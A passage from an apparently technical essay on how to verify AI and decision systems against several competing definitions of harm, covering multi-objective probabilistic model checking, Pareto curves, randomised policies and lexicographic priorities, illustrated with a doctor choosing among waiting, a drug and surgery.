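One can also compute the probability of harm under each definition first and then take the vote. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) allows questions that combine several probability bounds with "and" and "or", such as whether a policy keeps the chance of harm at or below 0.2 on at least two of the three definitions. Surgery passes this test because its chance of harm is 0.2 on both the temporal and the non-comparative definitions. The drug fails because its chance of harm is 0.5 on two definitions. So with the same definitions and model, a vote on each run favours the drug, while a vote on the probabilities favours surgery. Anyone who proposes a majority rule has to specify which vote they mean.

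### Joint and separate probabilities

The joint probability is the probability that one run satisfies all the specifications together, and the "any" rule limits how far it may fall below 1. It can't be determined from the probabilities of satisfying each specification separately. The drug avoids counterfactual harm and temporal harm each with probability 0.5, but its joint probability is 0 because the patients who avoid one kind of harm suffer the other.

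Whether the separate figures or the joint probability matters depends on what people are unsure about. If a single definition is right for everybody, the separate figures are enough. The drug then harms either half of patients or none, and the figure of 1 under "any" is too high. But perhaps harm depends on what each person cares about, so the right definition varies from person to person. If type A patients hold the temporal view and type B patients the counterfactual one, the drug harms every patient by their own standard, and only the joint probability shows this.

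The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a result called the union bound or Boole's inequality. If a system violates each of k definitions with probability at most e, it violates at least one with probability at most k × e. For three definitions at 0.01 each, the limit is 0.03. The true probability ranges from the largest separate probability, if the violations overlap as much as possible, to the sum, if no run violates more than one definition.

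Control engineers use the bound to divide a risk budget among constraints. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) gives each constraint its own limit, and the limits may not add up to more than the total risk allowed. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) classes this as a safe approximation because anything that meets the separate limits also meets the joint one, though something can meet the joint limit without meeting the separate ones. The budget is usually divided equally, and according to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), the method tends to be quite conservative even with the best possible division.

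The bound is useless for the treatment example. The three separate chances of harm add up to 1 for every action, so the bound is the same for all of them, and every policy fails under any budget below 1. Even waiting fails, though its joint risk is only 0.5, because a type A patient who ends at 2 is harmed under two definitions and the sum counts him twice. Rival definitions of harm are likely to overlap in this way, since the people who write them want them to agree on the clear cases. Giving one definition a smaller share of the budget also means enforcing one side's view more strictly, a problem that engineers with physical constraints don't have.

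*Event Constrained Programming* gives an exact alternative: measure how far a run exceeds each limit and require the largest excess to be zero or less. In the treatment example, this means comparing each outcome with the highest of the patient's three levels, which is 5 for type A and 8 for type B.

### Asking for both kinds of guarantee

A regulator might want a limit for each definition and a joint limit as well. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) studies such combinations for requirements on long-run averages, such as a network's average speed. In one example, a policy must meet each of two requirements with probability at least 0.8. At most 0.2 of the runs can miss the first requirement and at most 0.2 can miss the second, so at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 must meet both.

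An algorithm can provably decide whether a policy meets a joint requirement in time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of averages. It only has to separate runs that meet every requirement from runs that don't. The algorithm for separate requirements sorts runs by exactly which requirements each run meets, which gives 8 groups for three requirements and over a million for twenty.

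Combining joint and separate requirements is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm is likely to be fast in every case. The proof uses a standard NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a set of statements can be marked true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a clause is something like "A or not B". In the proof's model, a policy goes through the statements over and over, marking each one true or false. The separate requirements force half of the runs to mark any given statement true every time and the other half to mark it false every time. The joint requirement is that at least half of the runs satisfy the list of clauses. A suitable policy exists exactly when some way of marking the statements satisfies every clause. With three or four definitions of harm, the NP-hardness matters little because the number of groups stays small.

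For definitions of the form "never reach a bad state", "any" is the easiest rule to check. The modeller marks a state as bad if at least one definition forbids it, and the checker computes the chance of reaching a marked state. Under "most" and "all", the checker must also track which definitions a run has already violated. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, prove that deciding whether some policy is certain to visit every one of several sets of states is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. If each set contains one definition's bad states, this is the problem of deciding whether some policy is certain to cause harm under "all".

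A percentile query sets a value for each quantity of interest and the probability with which a policy must reach that value. A traveller might want to arrive within an hour in 95% of cases and stay under a fuel limit in half of them. For harm, this allows a different tolerance for each definition. A hospital could require that at least 90% of patients stay at 3 or above and at least 50% at 5 or above, which a single joint threshold cannot express. The drug meets both conditions, but neither waiting nor surgery does.

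Randour and colleagues also show that meeting a percentile query can require a policy that randomises. Their example has two possible runs, each good in one respect and bad in the other. The query requires success in each respect with probability 0.5, so the only solution is to choose between the runs by tossing a fair coin. Randomising also helps the doctor. If she waits with probability 4/9 and operates with probability 5/9, the chance of harm is exactly 1/3 on each definition, whereas each action on its own has a chance of at least 0.5 on some definition. But her chance of harm under "any" is then 5/9, higher than if she always waited. The algorithms used to compute Pareto curves address the general problem of finding such policies.

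### Is "any" the cautious choice?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give an argument for caution that carries over to definitions of harm. Imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, and one unknown member is right. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the right member may be in the minority. But if it adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the true probability. The theories are mainly about how the world works, but they may also include different interpretations of "harm".

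This argument supports a weaker rule than the "any" rule. The committee takes the largest of the separate probabilities, which is 0.5 for the drug, rather than the joint figure of 1. If one definition is right for everybody, this weaker rule is cautious enough.

Both versions can forbid too much. In the treatment example, every policy has at least a 0.5 chance of harm under "any", and randomising doesn't help because a mixture of actions can't have a lower chance of harm than the safest of them. A hospital that set the limit at 0.4 would forbid the drug, surgery and waiting. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes this objection to strong versions of the principle that regulators should restrict risky activities before anyone has proved them harmful. Since inaction carries risks too, the principle forbids every option and gives no guidance. He argues that it seems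 to give guidance because people attend to only some of the risks, for instance when they believe that nature is benign. A hospital that used only the counterfactual definition would make a similar mistake by treating waiting as perfectly safe, although waiting lets half of the patients fall to 2.

Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chose one of ten actions in each of up to 25 rounds. A reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game. The guardrail was overcautious when it used a large set of theories, rejecting almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With very few theories, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common.

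In such a game, evidence can gradually rule out wrong theories, but it cannot rule out definitions of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that agree on every observation, one about harm and the other about recorded harm, and show that their relative plausibility never changes while the recording works. The same holds for two definitions that differ only in what they classify as harm. More data would make the doctor surer of her patient's type but would not help her eliminate any of the definitions on her list.

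### Thresholds, exemptions and a fallback

Defenders of "any" can allow some risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute prohibitions must do so, because almost every action has some chance of violating almost any rule. But he also shows that setting a threshold for acceptable risk leads to paradox. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and each of two treatments has an independent 0.03 chance of causing harm. Each treatment is permissible on its own, but giving both is not, because the combined risk is about 0.059.

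*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) answers an earlier version of this paradox by arguing that moral constraints protect individual people, not collections of them. If the two treatments go to different patients, neither patient faces a risk above the limit, and there is no reason to add the risks together. A verifier can therefore set its limits per person. This doesn't help if both treatments go to the same patient, so the model has to cover everything the system does to him. A per-person limit also permits a system to treat a million people at a risk of 0.03 each and harm about 30,000 of them. I don't see how a threshold alone could settle whether that is morally acceptable.

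Another solution is to exempt small losses, as Hanna does with the minimum size that excluded the golf clubs. The drug looked worst under "any" only because that rule treated a small loss like a death. Suppose the counterfactual and temporal definitions ignore losses of two points or less. Type A patients lose one point from the drug and type B patients lose two, so the drug's chance of harm under "any" drops from 1 to 0. The chance for surgery drops to 0.2, and the chance for waiting stays at 0.5.

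A case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, supports this exemption. A doctor can treat a patient's skin condition with one of three drugs. The first will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should give the first drug, although it is the only one certain not to be the best. An action can be open to some objection in every case and still be the right choice, if the objections are minor.

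One can also ignore whole definitions. Bengio and colleagues ignore a theory if its probability is less than a minimum share of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a minimum share of 0.2, they would ignore the third theory. In the treatment example, dropping the counterfactual definition gives surgery a 0.2 chance of harm under "any", but dropping either of the others instead leaves every policy with at least a 0.5 chance.

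Exempting side effects is less promising. Some absolutists prohibit only intentional harm, and hope that people can at least be certain of their own intentions. Huemer answers that they can't be, since people may have unconscious intentions. A verifier has a more basic problem, because a run does not show what anyone intended.

Finally, the designer can name a fallback that is always permitted, such as waiting, shutting down or handing over to a human. The system then always has a permitted action, but the fallback may still cause harm. If the doctor's fallback is to wait, half of her patients still fall to 2. Exempting waiting also favors the counterfactual definition, under which waiting can never count as harm, even though the "any" rule was supposed to treat the definitions alike. The exemption is easier to defend when the fallback is brief and leaves the other options open, as when the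 doctor waits an hour for a colleague's advice.

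## Which combinations of guarantees can a system achieve at once?

The "any", "most" and "all" rules merge the definitions of harm into one, so the merged figure doesn't show how a system does on each one. An engineer can instead keep the definitions separate and use multi-objective probabilistic model checking to find which lists of probabilities are achievable. A list is achievable if a single policy reaches or exceeds every entry. In the treatment example, with the entries in the order counterfactual, temporal, non-comparative, the list (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is achievable because waiting meets all three entries. The list (1, 0.8, 1), which combines the best figure for each definition, is not achievable.

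### Three kinds of query

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of query about a model with several specifications.

An achievability query sets a threshold for every specification, and the answer is "yes" if some policy meets them all. For the thresholds (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), the answer is "yes". No single action meets all three, but choosing waiting with probability 4/9 and surgery with probability 5/9 does, because this mixture avoids harm with probability 2/3 on every definition.

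A numerical query sets thresholds for all the specifications but one, and the answer is the highest achievable probability for the remaining one. If the probability of no non-comparative harm must be at least 0.75, the highest achievable probability of no counterfactual harm is also 0.75. The doctor achieves this by waiting or giving the drug, each with probability 0.5. She can't do better because the two probabilities add up to 1.5 for waiting, 1.5 for the drug and 1.2 for surgery, so no mixture has a total above 1.5. If the probability of no temporal harm must also be at least 0.6, the highest achievable probability of no counterfactual harm drops to 0.65. The doctor then waits with probability 11/30, gives the drug with probability 9/30 and operates with probability 10/30.

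The answer to a Pareto query is the Pareto curve, the set of all achievable lists in which no entry can rise unless another falls. With three definitions, this set is a surface. In the treatment example, it is a flat triangle with waiting, the drug and surgery at its corners.

### From temporal logic to linear inequalities

The doctor has only three actions to compare. A model with 1,000 states and two actions in each has 2^1000 policies that neither randomise nor use memory, and infinitely many that do. Etessami and colleagues showed in 2007 how to answer an achievability query without going through the policies. Their method has four steps:

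1. Build an automaton for each specification. This is a small machine that reads a run one state at a time and remembers only what matters to the specification. For G (request → F answer), it remembers whether a request is still unanswered.
2. Combine the automata with the MDP. A state of the combined model, called the product, consists of a state of the system and a state of every automaton. A policy can then react to the relevant history by looking only at the current state.
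3. For each set of specifications, find the states from which some policy satisfies the whole set with probability 1. In those states, add an action that commits to the set and leads to a final state labelled with it. The query is now about which final states a policy can reach, and with what probability.
4. Solve a system of linear inequalities whose solutions correspond to policies.

The treatment example needs little of this, because every run ends in a state that determines the result under all three definitions. A successful operation on a type B patient gets the label {temporal, non-comparative}, and a failed operation gets an empty label.

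The unknowns in step 4 are the numbers y(s, a), where y(s, a) is how many times, on average, the policy takes action a in state s. In every state that is not final, departures must equal arrivals:

Σ_a y(s, a) = start(s) + Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) · y(s′, a′).

Here start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. Suppose the robot on the grid always heads east from its first square and leaves that square with probability 0.6 at each attempt. The expected number of attempts, y, then satisfies y = 1 + 0.4y, so y = 5/3. Etessami and colleagues first remove states from which a run can never reach a final state, because a run stuck there could make the expected number of visits infinite.

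For each specification, one more inequality requires the expected number of arrivals at final states with that specification in their label to be at least the threshold. A run enters a final state at most once, so this expected number is a probability. For the doctor and the thresholds (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), writing w, d and g for the three actions (wait, drug, surgery), the whole system is

- w + d + g = 1, with none of them negative;
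- w + 0.5d + 0.4g ≥ 0.6;
- 0.5w + 0.5d + 0.8g ≥ 0.6;
- 0.5w + d + 0.8g ≥ 0.6.

One solution is w = 4/9, d = 0, g = 5/9. A solution defines a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in s. If no solution exists, no policy meets the thresholds.

### Why policies need coins and memory

With a single specification, the best policy never has to randomise. With several, it may have to randomise and remember the result. An example from Etessami and colleagues can be pictured as a robot at a charger, which can stay there or leave for a depot from which it cannot return. One specification is that the robot visits the charger infinitely often, the other that it visits the depot infinitely often, and each must have a positive probability. A robot that doesn't randomise either stays forever or leaves for certain, so one of the probabilities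 is 0. A robot that tosses a coin on every visit to the charger will sooner or later leave, so its probability of visiting the charger infinitely often is 0. Both probabilities are positive if the robot tosses a coin once and sticks to the result.

The action added in step 3 handles this. In the enlarged model, the robot chooses at random between committing to the charger and going to the depot, and it needs no memory because it makes the choice only once. When the strategy is translated back to the original model, the robot has to remember its commitment.

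### Running time and the size of the curve

The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but it can be doubly exponential in the length of the specifications if they are in temporal logic. This worst-case bound is the same for several specifications as for one. In practice, the product can still grow quickly. For example, three automata with four states each can make the model 64 times larger.

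Computing the exact Pareto curve is harder than answering an achievability query. Etessami and colleagues prove that even for two specifications of the form "eventually reach this state", a model with n states can have a curve with n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n, so no algorithm can list all the corners in polynomial time.

The proof starts from road networks in which each road has two weights, such as travel time and toll. Earlier work had constructed networks with this many corner trade-offs between the two. Etessami and colleagues turn each junction into a state and each road into an action. Taking a road leads to the next junction with probability 1/2, to a red state with a small probability that falls as the road's travel time rises, and to a blue state with a small probability that falls as its toll rises. Each junction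 is half as likely to be reached as the one before, so they double the red and blue probabilities at each stage. The probability of ending in the red state is then a constant minus a multiple of the route's total travel time, and the probability of ending in the blue state is a constant minus a multiple of its total toll. Every corner trade-off between travel time and toll therefore becomes a corner of the Pareto curve.

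An approximate curve takes less time to compute. For any ε > 0, an algorithm can find a set of achievable lists such that every achievable list is at most 1 + ε times some list in the set, entry by entry. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, a true value of 0.8 appears as at least 0.792, which is close enough for most disputes about harm.

### Searching with weights

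Linear programs become slow on large models, and they handle time limits such as "within 100 steps" badly. The method of Forejt and colleagues replaces the one large program with a series of ordinary single-objective problems. To decide whether a target list is achievable:

1. Choose non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that give the target a higher weighted sum than any list found so far. At the start, any weights will do.
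2. Find a policy with the highest possible weighted sum of probabilities.
3. If this sum is lower than the target's, stop. The target is unachievable.
4. Otherwise, add the policy's list of probabilities to the lists found so far.
5. If some mixture of these lists reaches or exceeds every entry of the target, stop. The target is achievable. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

For the target (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), putting all the weight on the counterfactual definition leads to waiting, which achieves (1, 0.5, 0.5). Putting it all on the temporal definition leads to surgery, which achieves (0.4, 0.8, 0.8). An even mixture of waiting and surgery achieves (0.7, 0.65, 0.65), which exceeds the target in every component, so the answer is "yes" after two rounds.

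The same two rounds are not enough for (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). A mixture would have to wait at least half the time to reach 0.7 on the counterfactual definition, but at most a third of the time to reach 0.7 on the temporal one. If the counterfactual definition has weight 1/3 and the temporal definition has weight 2/3, the target's weighted sum is 0.7. With these weights, waiting and surgery both score 2/3 and the drug scores 0.5, all below 0.7, so the answer is "no".

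The procedure works because the achievable lists form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable lists is also achievable. The doctor can achieve the mixture by tossing a suitably biased coin at the start to choose between the two policies. A flat surface can separate a convex set from any target outside it, and the slope of that surface gives the weights that show the target is unachievable. If the set had dents, an unachievable target could lie in one, and no choice of weights would reveal it.

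For a Pareto query with two specifications, the algorithm keeps an inner and an outer approximation of the Pareto curve. The inner one is built from mixtures of the lists found so far. The outer one is built from the highest weighted sums, and no policy can go beyond it. The algorithm keeps choosing weights where the gap between the two approximations is widest, until the gap is small enough.

In the worst case the number of rounds is exponential, but in the 2012 experiments a numerical query never took more than eight. On a model of a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, the linear program took 144 seconds and the new method took 0.87 seconds. The new method was up to about 150 times faster and could handle models about 20 times larger. The largest model, a scheduling problem with 2,457,510 states, took about 66 minutes for a numerical query and 89 minutes for the Pareto curve. Adding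 a third specification made the curve much slower to compute. For a team-formation protocol with 907,993 states, it raised the number of rounds from 6 to 57 and the time from 13 seconds to 142.

### Evidence that others can check

Model checkers usually solve the single-objective problems in step 2 by value iteration, which improves an estimate for every state until the changes become tiny, but this does not prove that the estimate is close to the true value. Model checkers are also complex programs and have had bugs. An incorrect result is especially serious when the parties to a dispute about harm all have to rely on it. Baier, Chau and colleagues therefore make the model checker output a certificate that a much simpler program can verify (*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, 2025).

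The certificate for a "yes" is essentially a solution y of the linear inequalities, which the verifier checks by substituting the numbers. For a "no", it includes a set of weights and evidence that every policy's weighted sum is lower than the target's. The weights 1/3 and 2/3 work for (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), which can be confirmed by calculating three sums. The certificate must also show that step 3 of the reduction correctly identified where a run can stay forever and which specifications it can satisfy there.

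Producing certificates takes little extra computation for most of the models tested. A standard first step is to identify the parts of a model in which a run can stay forever, and certifying this step added less than 25% to the running time for about 88% of 167 models. Certifying the answer to a whole query often took at most twice as long as computing it, though a few of the 165 test cases took far longer. A certificate's size grows in proportion to the model's size but exponentially with the number of specifications. Some such growth is probably unavoidable for "no" answers, because Baier and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a run can settle in a part of the model that satisfies every listed specification.

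A certificate shows only that the calculation is correct. It will still pass if surgery actually succeeds 70% of the time instead of 80%, or if the non-comparative minimum should have been 4.5.

### How large can the model be?

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) tests the limits of exhaustive tools and offers an alternative based on simulation. It represents each policy by a 32-bit number, so a policy takes up almost no memory, however large the model is. Whenever the simulation reaches a state with a choice, a hash function combines the number with the state to pick an action. The program samples thousands of random policies, estimates all the probabilities for each with a margin of error, and takes mixtures of the pessimistic ends of these margins. Every list of probabilities it reports is achievable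 with a chosen level of confidence, which was 90% in the experiments.

The table shows some of the 40 test cases. The last column gives the factor by which the sampled curve would have to improve to cover the true one, so 1 is perfect. Ranges span different versions and settings of the method.

| Model | Specifications | States | Exhaustive tool | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 6–13 s | 7–19 |
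| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 3–28 s | 1.7–3.1 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 10–28 s | 44–117 |
| Fruit tree, depth 7 | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.0–1.4 |
| Fruit tree, depth 30 | 2 | about 2.7 billion | over 1 hour | 3–11 s | unknown |

In these tests, exhaustive tools computed the Pareto curve for two specifications on models with up to 28.3 million states, and the largest took 52 minutes. With six specifications, they could not compute the curve for a model with 317 states. Anyone with a long list of harm definitions will therefore reach the limit on specifications before the limit on states, although an achievability query is still much easier than computing the full curve.

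Sampling avoids both limits and can show that a combination is achievable. It can't show that a combination is impossible, because the program may not have tried the policy that achieves it. Sampling can therefore help a designer who needs one good policy, but it can't establish that no attacker can push the probability of harm above a given threshold.

### What this means for learned systems

A situation described by thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states. Some definitions of harm also need information such as a listener's beliefs, which multiplies the number of states. A language model that writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possible replies. That is too many to check one by one, so an engineer has to model something smaller than the system.

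*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated car driven by a neural network that had learned to drive without delays between observing and acting. When the researchers added a fixed delay of 0.3 seconds, the car's probability of leaving the lane rose from 0.0001 to 0.54. They addressed this with a switch that hands control to a simpler, rule-based controller when an observation comes late. The switch can use either of two such controllers and wait either 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, which gives four configurations, and it can also randomise among them.

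The MDP describes the switch and represents the network only through probabilities. The researchers assumed a distribution for the delays and estimated the other probabilities from simulations. They then checked the cost of running the controllers and the probabilities of a short time to collision, a short distance to the car ahead and a lane departure. For delays averaging 0.2 seconds, the system could meet respective limits of 2.0, 0.040, 0.23 and 0.174 on these four quantities at once, but not limits of 1.9, 0.035, 0.22 and 0.169. No configuration could bring the probability of lane departure below 0.164.

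These guarantees are about the switch, and they assume that the network keeps behaving as it did in the simulator. On a different kind of road, the probabilities may be wrong, in which case the proof doesn't apply to the car.

One can state an assumption about one component explicitly and check what it guarantees about another. Etessami and colleagues describe a rule for doing this when the first component feeds the second. Suppose we want to show that the second component is safe with probability at least r₂ whenever the first meets its own requirement with probability at least r₁. We search for a policy that meets the requirement with probability at least r₁ but keeps the second component safe with probability below r₂. If no such policy exists, the guarantee holds for any first component that meets its requirement with probability at least r₁, including a neural network that nobody understands.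 Tests have to establish r₁, which is the hard part for an open-ended system because users will give it inputs the testers never thought of.

### Is it acceptable to randomise between harms?

All the algorithms that exploit convexity assume that a policy may choose actions at random. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) rules this out, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. The paper studies MDPs in which several moral theories judge the outcomes, and its main example shows the drawback of excluding randomness.

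Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. In each hour that he waits, he dies with probability 0.6. He could steal insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If he does, both survive with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Suppose one specification is that Hal survives and another that Carla does. Their numbers then imply the following:

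| Policy | Hal survives | Carla survives |
|---|---|---|
| Wait both hours | 0.16 | 1 |
| Steal at once | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wait an hour, then steal if still alive | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Steal at once with probability 0.4, otherwise wait both hours | 0.396 | 0.90 |

The lottery in the last row gives Carla the same chance of survival as waiting an hour and then stealing, and gives Hal a better one. Someone who bans lotteries and wants Carla's chance to be at least 0.9 must therefore accept a lower chance for Hal, with no gain for Carla. The objection to the lottery is that Hal would be deciding at random whether to commit a theft that endangers someone else. If the theft is wrong, he does wrong with probability 0.4, and if saving his life justifies it, he forgoes a justified theft with probability 0.6.

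Lotteries are most plausible when people have equal claims to something they cannot all have, such as the last place in a school, because a coin toss gives each of them a fair chance. The treatment example has only one patient and three definitions, so the toss does not share anything out between people. It does give the patient insurance, because before the toss her chance of avoiding harm is 2/3 whichever definition is right.

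Randomizing gives protection only until the coin is tossed. If the coin lands on "wait", the probability of no temporal harm is 0.5, the same as if the doctor had never considered surgery. The toss is also the only reason the doctor can give this patient for treating her differently from the last one. A hospital could instead treat patients in a fixed rotation of four waits and then five operations, but a patient's place in the queue is no better a reason than a coin toss. If the patient has a view about what would harm her, the doctor can ask her instead of using a coin or a rotation.

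Choosing at random among several options doesn't help anyone willing to put weights on the definitions, because the weighted sum of a mixture is an average of the options' weighted sums and so is never higher than the best of them. Randomising helps only when the system must meet a separate minimum for each definition. A regulator can reasonably require this when it has to satisfy people who disagree.

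Banning coin tosses also makes the problem harder to compute. Without them, the achievable set has dents, and the weighted-sum method can miss policies that lie in them. For example, no weights make "wait an hour, then steal" the best policy for Hal, although under a ban it is the only one of the three that gives Carla at least 0.9 and Hal more than 0.16. The general problem becomes NP-hard. Suppose a clinic receives one of n patients, each equally likely. For patient i, one treatment avoids only temporal harm and another avoids only counterfactual harm, each with probability aᵢ. Achieving the same probability on both definitions without wasting any then requires splitting the numbers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal sums, a well-known NP-complete problem. If coins are allowed, the doctor can achieve this by tossing one to choose each patient's treatment.

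If a system is allowed to randomise, the timing of its random choices affects how easily it can be audited. A solution of the linear program may require a random choice in every state. The method of Forejt and colleagues needs only one at the start, after which the system follows a fixed plan. Both approaches can give the same probabilities, but a single recorded choice is much easier to audit because any later departure from the plan must be an error or a breach, not chance.

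### What the Pareto curve leaves open

A Pareto curve shows how much a system must give up under other definitions of harm to improve under one of them. Two people who disagree about harm can both accept the trade-offs it shows. Moving from waiting towards the drug loses one percentage point on the counterfactual definition for each point gained on the non-comparative one, and doesn't change the result on the temporal definition. Moving from waiting towards surgery loses two points on the counterfactual definition for each point gained on the non-comparative one, but also gains one point on the temporal definition.

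The curve also excludes policies that are worse than necessary. Suppose the hospital considers a half dose that avoids harm with probability 0.6 under each definition. The lottery between waiting and surgery achieves 2/3 under each, so the half dose is not on the curve. If the hospital rejects lotteries, the half dose is worth considering again, because none of the other three actions reaches 0.6 under every definition.

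With only the original three actions, the three chances of harm always add up to 1, even for mixtures of the actions, so any policy that does better than another on one definition must do worse on at least one other. Every possible policy is therefore on the curve, and computing it doesn't help the doctor choose.

Choosing a point requires knowing how much the definitions matter relative to each other, for instance from one's credence in each. Su and colleagues set ideal values and find the policy that comes closest to them. For the four limits that could not all be met at once, the closest policy had a cost of 1.90 and probabilities of 0.040, 0.219 and 0.172. It met the limits on cost and on distance to the car ahead and narrowly missed the other two. They measure closeness by squared distance, which treats an extra 0.01 in cost as equal to an extra 0.01 in the probability of leaving the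 lane. Somebody has to decide whether that is right, and also how to weigh a point of counterfactual harm against a point of temporal harm.

The curve also depends on which definitions are included. With the non-comparative definition alone, the drug is the only optimal choice. Adding the temporal definition puts surgery on the curve too, along with mixtures of the two, and adding the counterfactual definition puts every remaining policy on it, including waiting. A new definition can remove a policy from the curve only by breaking a tie. A developer whose system does badly on every existing definition can therefore defend it as Pareto-optimal by proposing another on which it does best.

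## What happens when the definitions are put in order of priority?

With a ranking of the definitions, one can select a policy without deciding how many percentage points under one definition are worth a point under another. The usual method is lexicographic order, in which a lower criterion matters only among options that tie on every higher one. When comparing two lists of probabilities, one prefers the list with the higher number at the first entry where they differ, so (1, 0.5, 0.5) beats (0.99, 1, 1).

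### Solving one objective at a time

Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, give an algorithm for stochastic games, which are MDPs with an opponent who makes some of the choices. A game is the right model when a system must keep its guarantees whatever its users or attackers do. Each objective is either to reach certain states or to avoid them, so a harm definition of the form "never reach a bad state" fits directly. The algorithm works as follows:

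1. For the most important objective, compute the highest probability that the system can guarantee from each state, whatever the opponent does.
2. Delete every action, of either player, that is worse on this objective than the best one available to that player.
3. Solve the next objective in what remains of the game, delete again, and continue down the list.

Even after the algorithm deletes every action that lowers the probability of meeting the first objective, the remaining actions can produce a policy that never meets it. Suppose a rescue robot's first objective is to reach a trapped person and its second is to avoid damage. Waiting in the corridor for another minute doesn't lower the probability of an eventual rescue, so the algorithm keeps that action. It can then satisfy the second objective by having the robot wait forever, since a robot that does so never gets damaged. In an example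 from the paper, the best list of probabilities is (1/2, 1/4), but a policy that uses only the remaining actions can end up with (0, 1). Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by making the policy continue until it has either achieved the first objective or lost all chance of it. They score each state where that can happen by how well the system can meet the second objective from there. The problem can't arise if every objective is to avoid some kind of harm, but it can if an objective such as "cure the patient" ranks above a harm definition.

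The resulting policies are simpler than those needed for points on a Pareto curve. They never have to randomise, and they need only one bit of memory per objective, to record whether the run has already visited that objective's set of states. This memory can be necessary because it is sometimes better to achieve a lower-priority objective before going somewhere the opponent can block the way back.

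Ranking also makes the computation easier. Without a ranking, nobody knew in 2020 whether any algorithm could solve stochastic games with several reachability objectives. With a ranking and a fixed number of objectives, deciding whether the system can guarantee a given list is in NP ∩ coNP, as it is for a single objective. If the number of objectives can grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which follows from a theorem by Randour and colleagues about visiting several sets of states. The algorithm may have to solve 2ⁿ − 1 smaller games for n objectives, or seven for three definitions of harm.

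In the largest test, a game with 1,436,404 states and three objectives took 281 seconds, compared with 172 seconds for solving the three objectives separately. The tests also show how much choice remains after the first objective is applied. In a model of a robot rescuing a panicking person from a burning building, states had 2.52 actions on average before the first deletion and 1.01 after it, so the second objective, avoiding damage to the robot, had almost no influence. In a dice game, the average stayed at 1.48.

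A lower-priority objective affects the choice only when options tie exactly on every objective above it, and exact ties are hard to detect in software. The implementation by Chatterjee and colleagues uses value iteration, so its probabilities are approximate. A small error in these probabilities for the first objective can therefore break a tie that the second objective should have decided.

### Priorities and slack in the treatment example

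In the treatment example, no two actions tie for first place on any definition, so the definition ranked first determines which action is chosen. The order of the other two makes no difference.

Slack softens the ranking by keeping an option in consideration if it falls short of the best on a higher criterion by no more than a set amount. Suppose the counterfactual definition comes first and the non-comparative one second, and the doctor chooses among the three single actions. Waiting avoids counterfactual harm with probability 1 and the drug avoids it with probability 0.5, so slack below 0.5 has no effect. With slack of 0.5, the drug qualifies, and the doctor chooses it because it avoids non-comparative harm with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for waiting. The table gives the results for all six rankings, with slack on the top definition only.

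| Ranking | Choice without slack | Smallest slack that changes it | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, temporal, non-comparative | Wait | 0.5 | Drug |
| Counterfactual, non-comparative, temporal | Wait | 0.5 | Drug |
| Temporal, counterfactual, non-comparative | Surgery | 0.3 | Wait |
| Temporal, non-comparative, counterfactual | Surgery | 0.3 | Drug |
| Non-comparative, counterfactual, temporal | Drug | 0.5 | Wait |
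| Non-comparative, temporal, counterfactual | Drug | 0.2 | Surgery |

A slack of 0.5 allows the doctor to harm half of her patients according to the top-priority definition. A hospital that wants the lower definitions to have any effect has to give up most of what "priority" normally means.

If the doctor may randomise, slack has a gradual effect. When the counterfactual definition comes first, the non-comparative one comes second and the slack is 0.25, she tosses a fair coin to choose between waiting and giving the drug. She did the same to answer a numerical query about the Pareto curve. With two definitions, using slack amounts to making such a query with the threshold set a fixed distance below the best achievable value.

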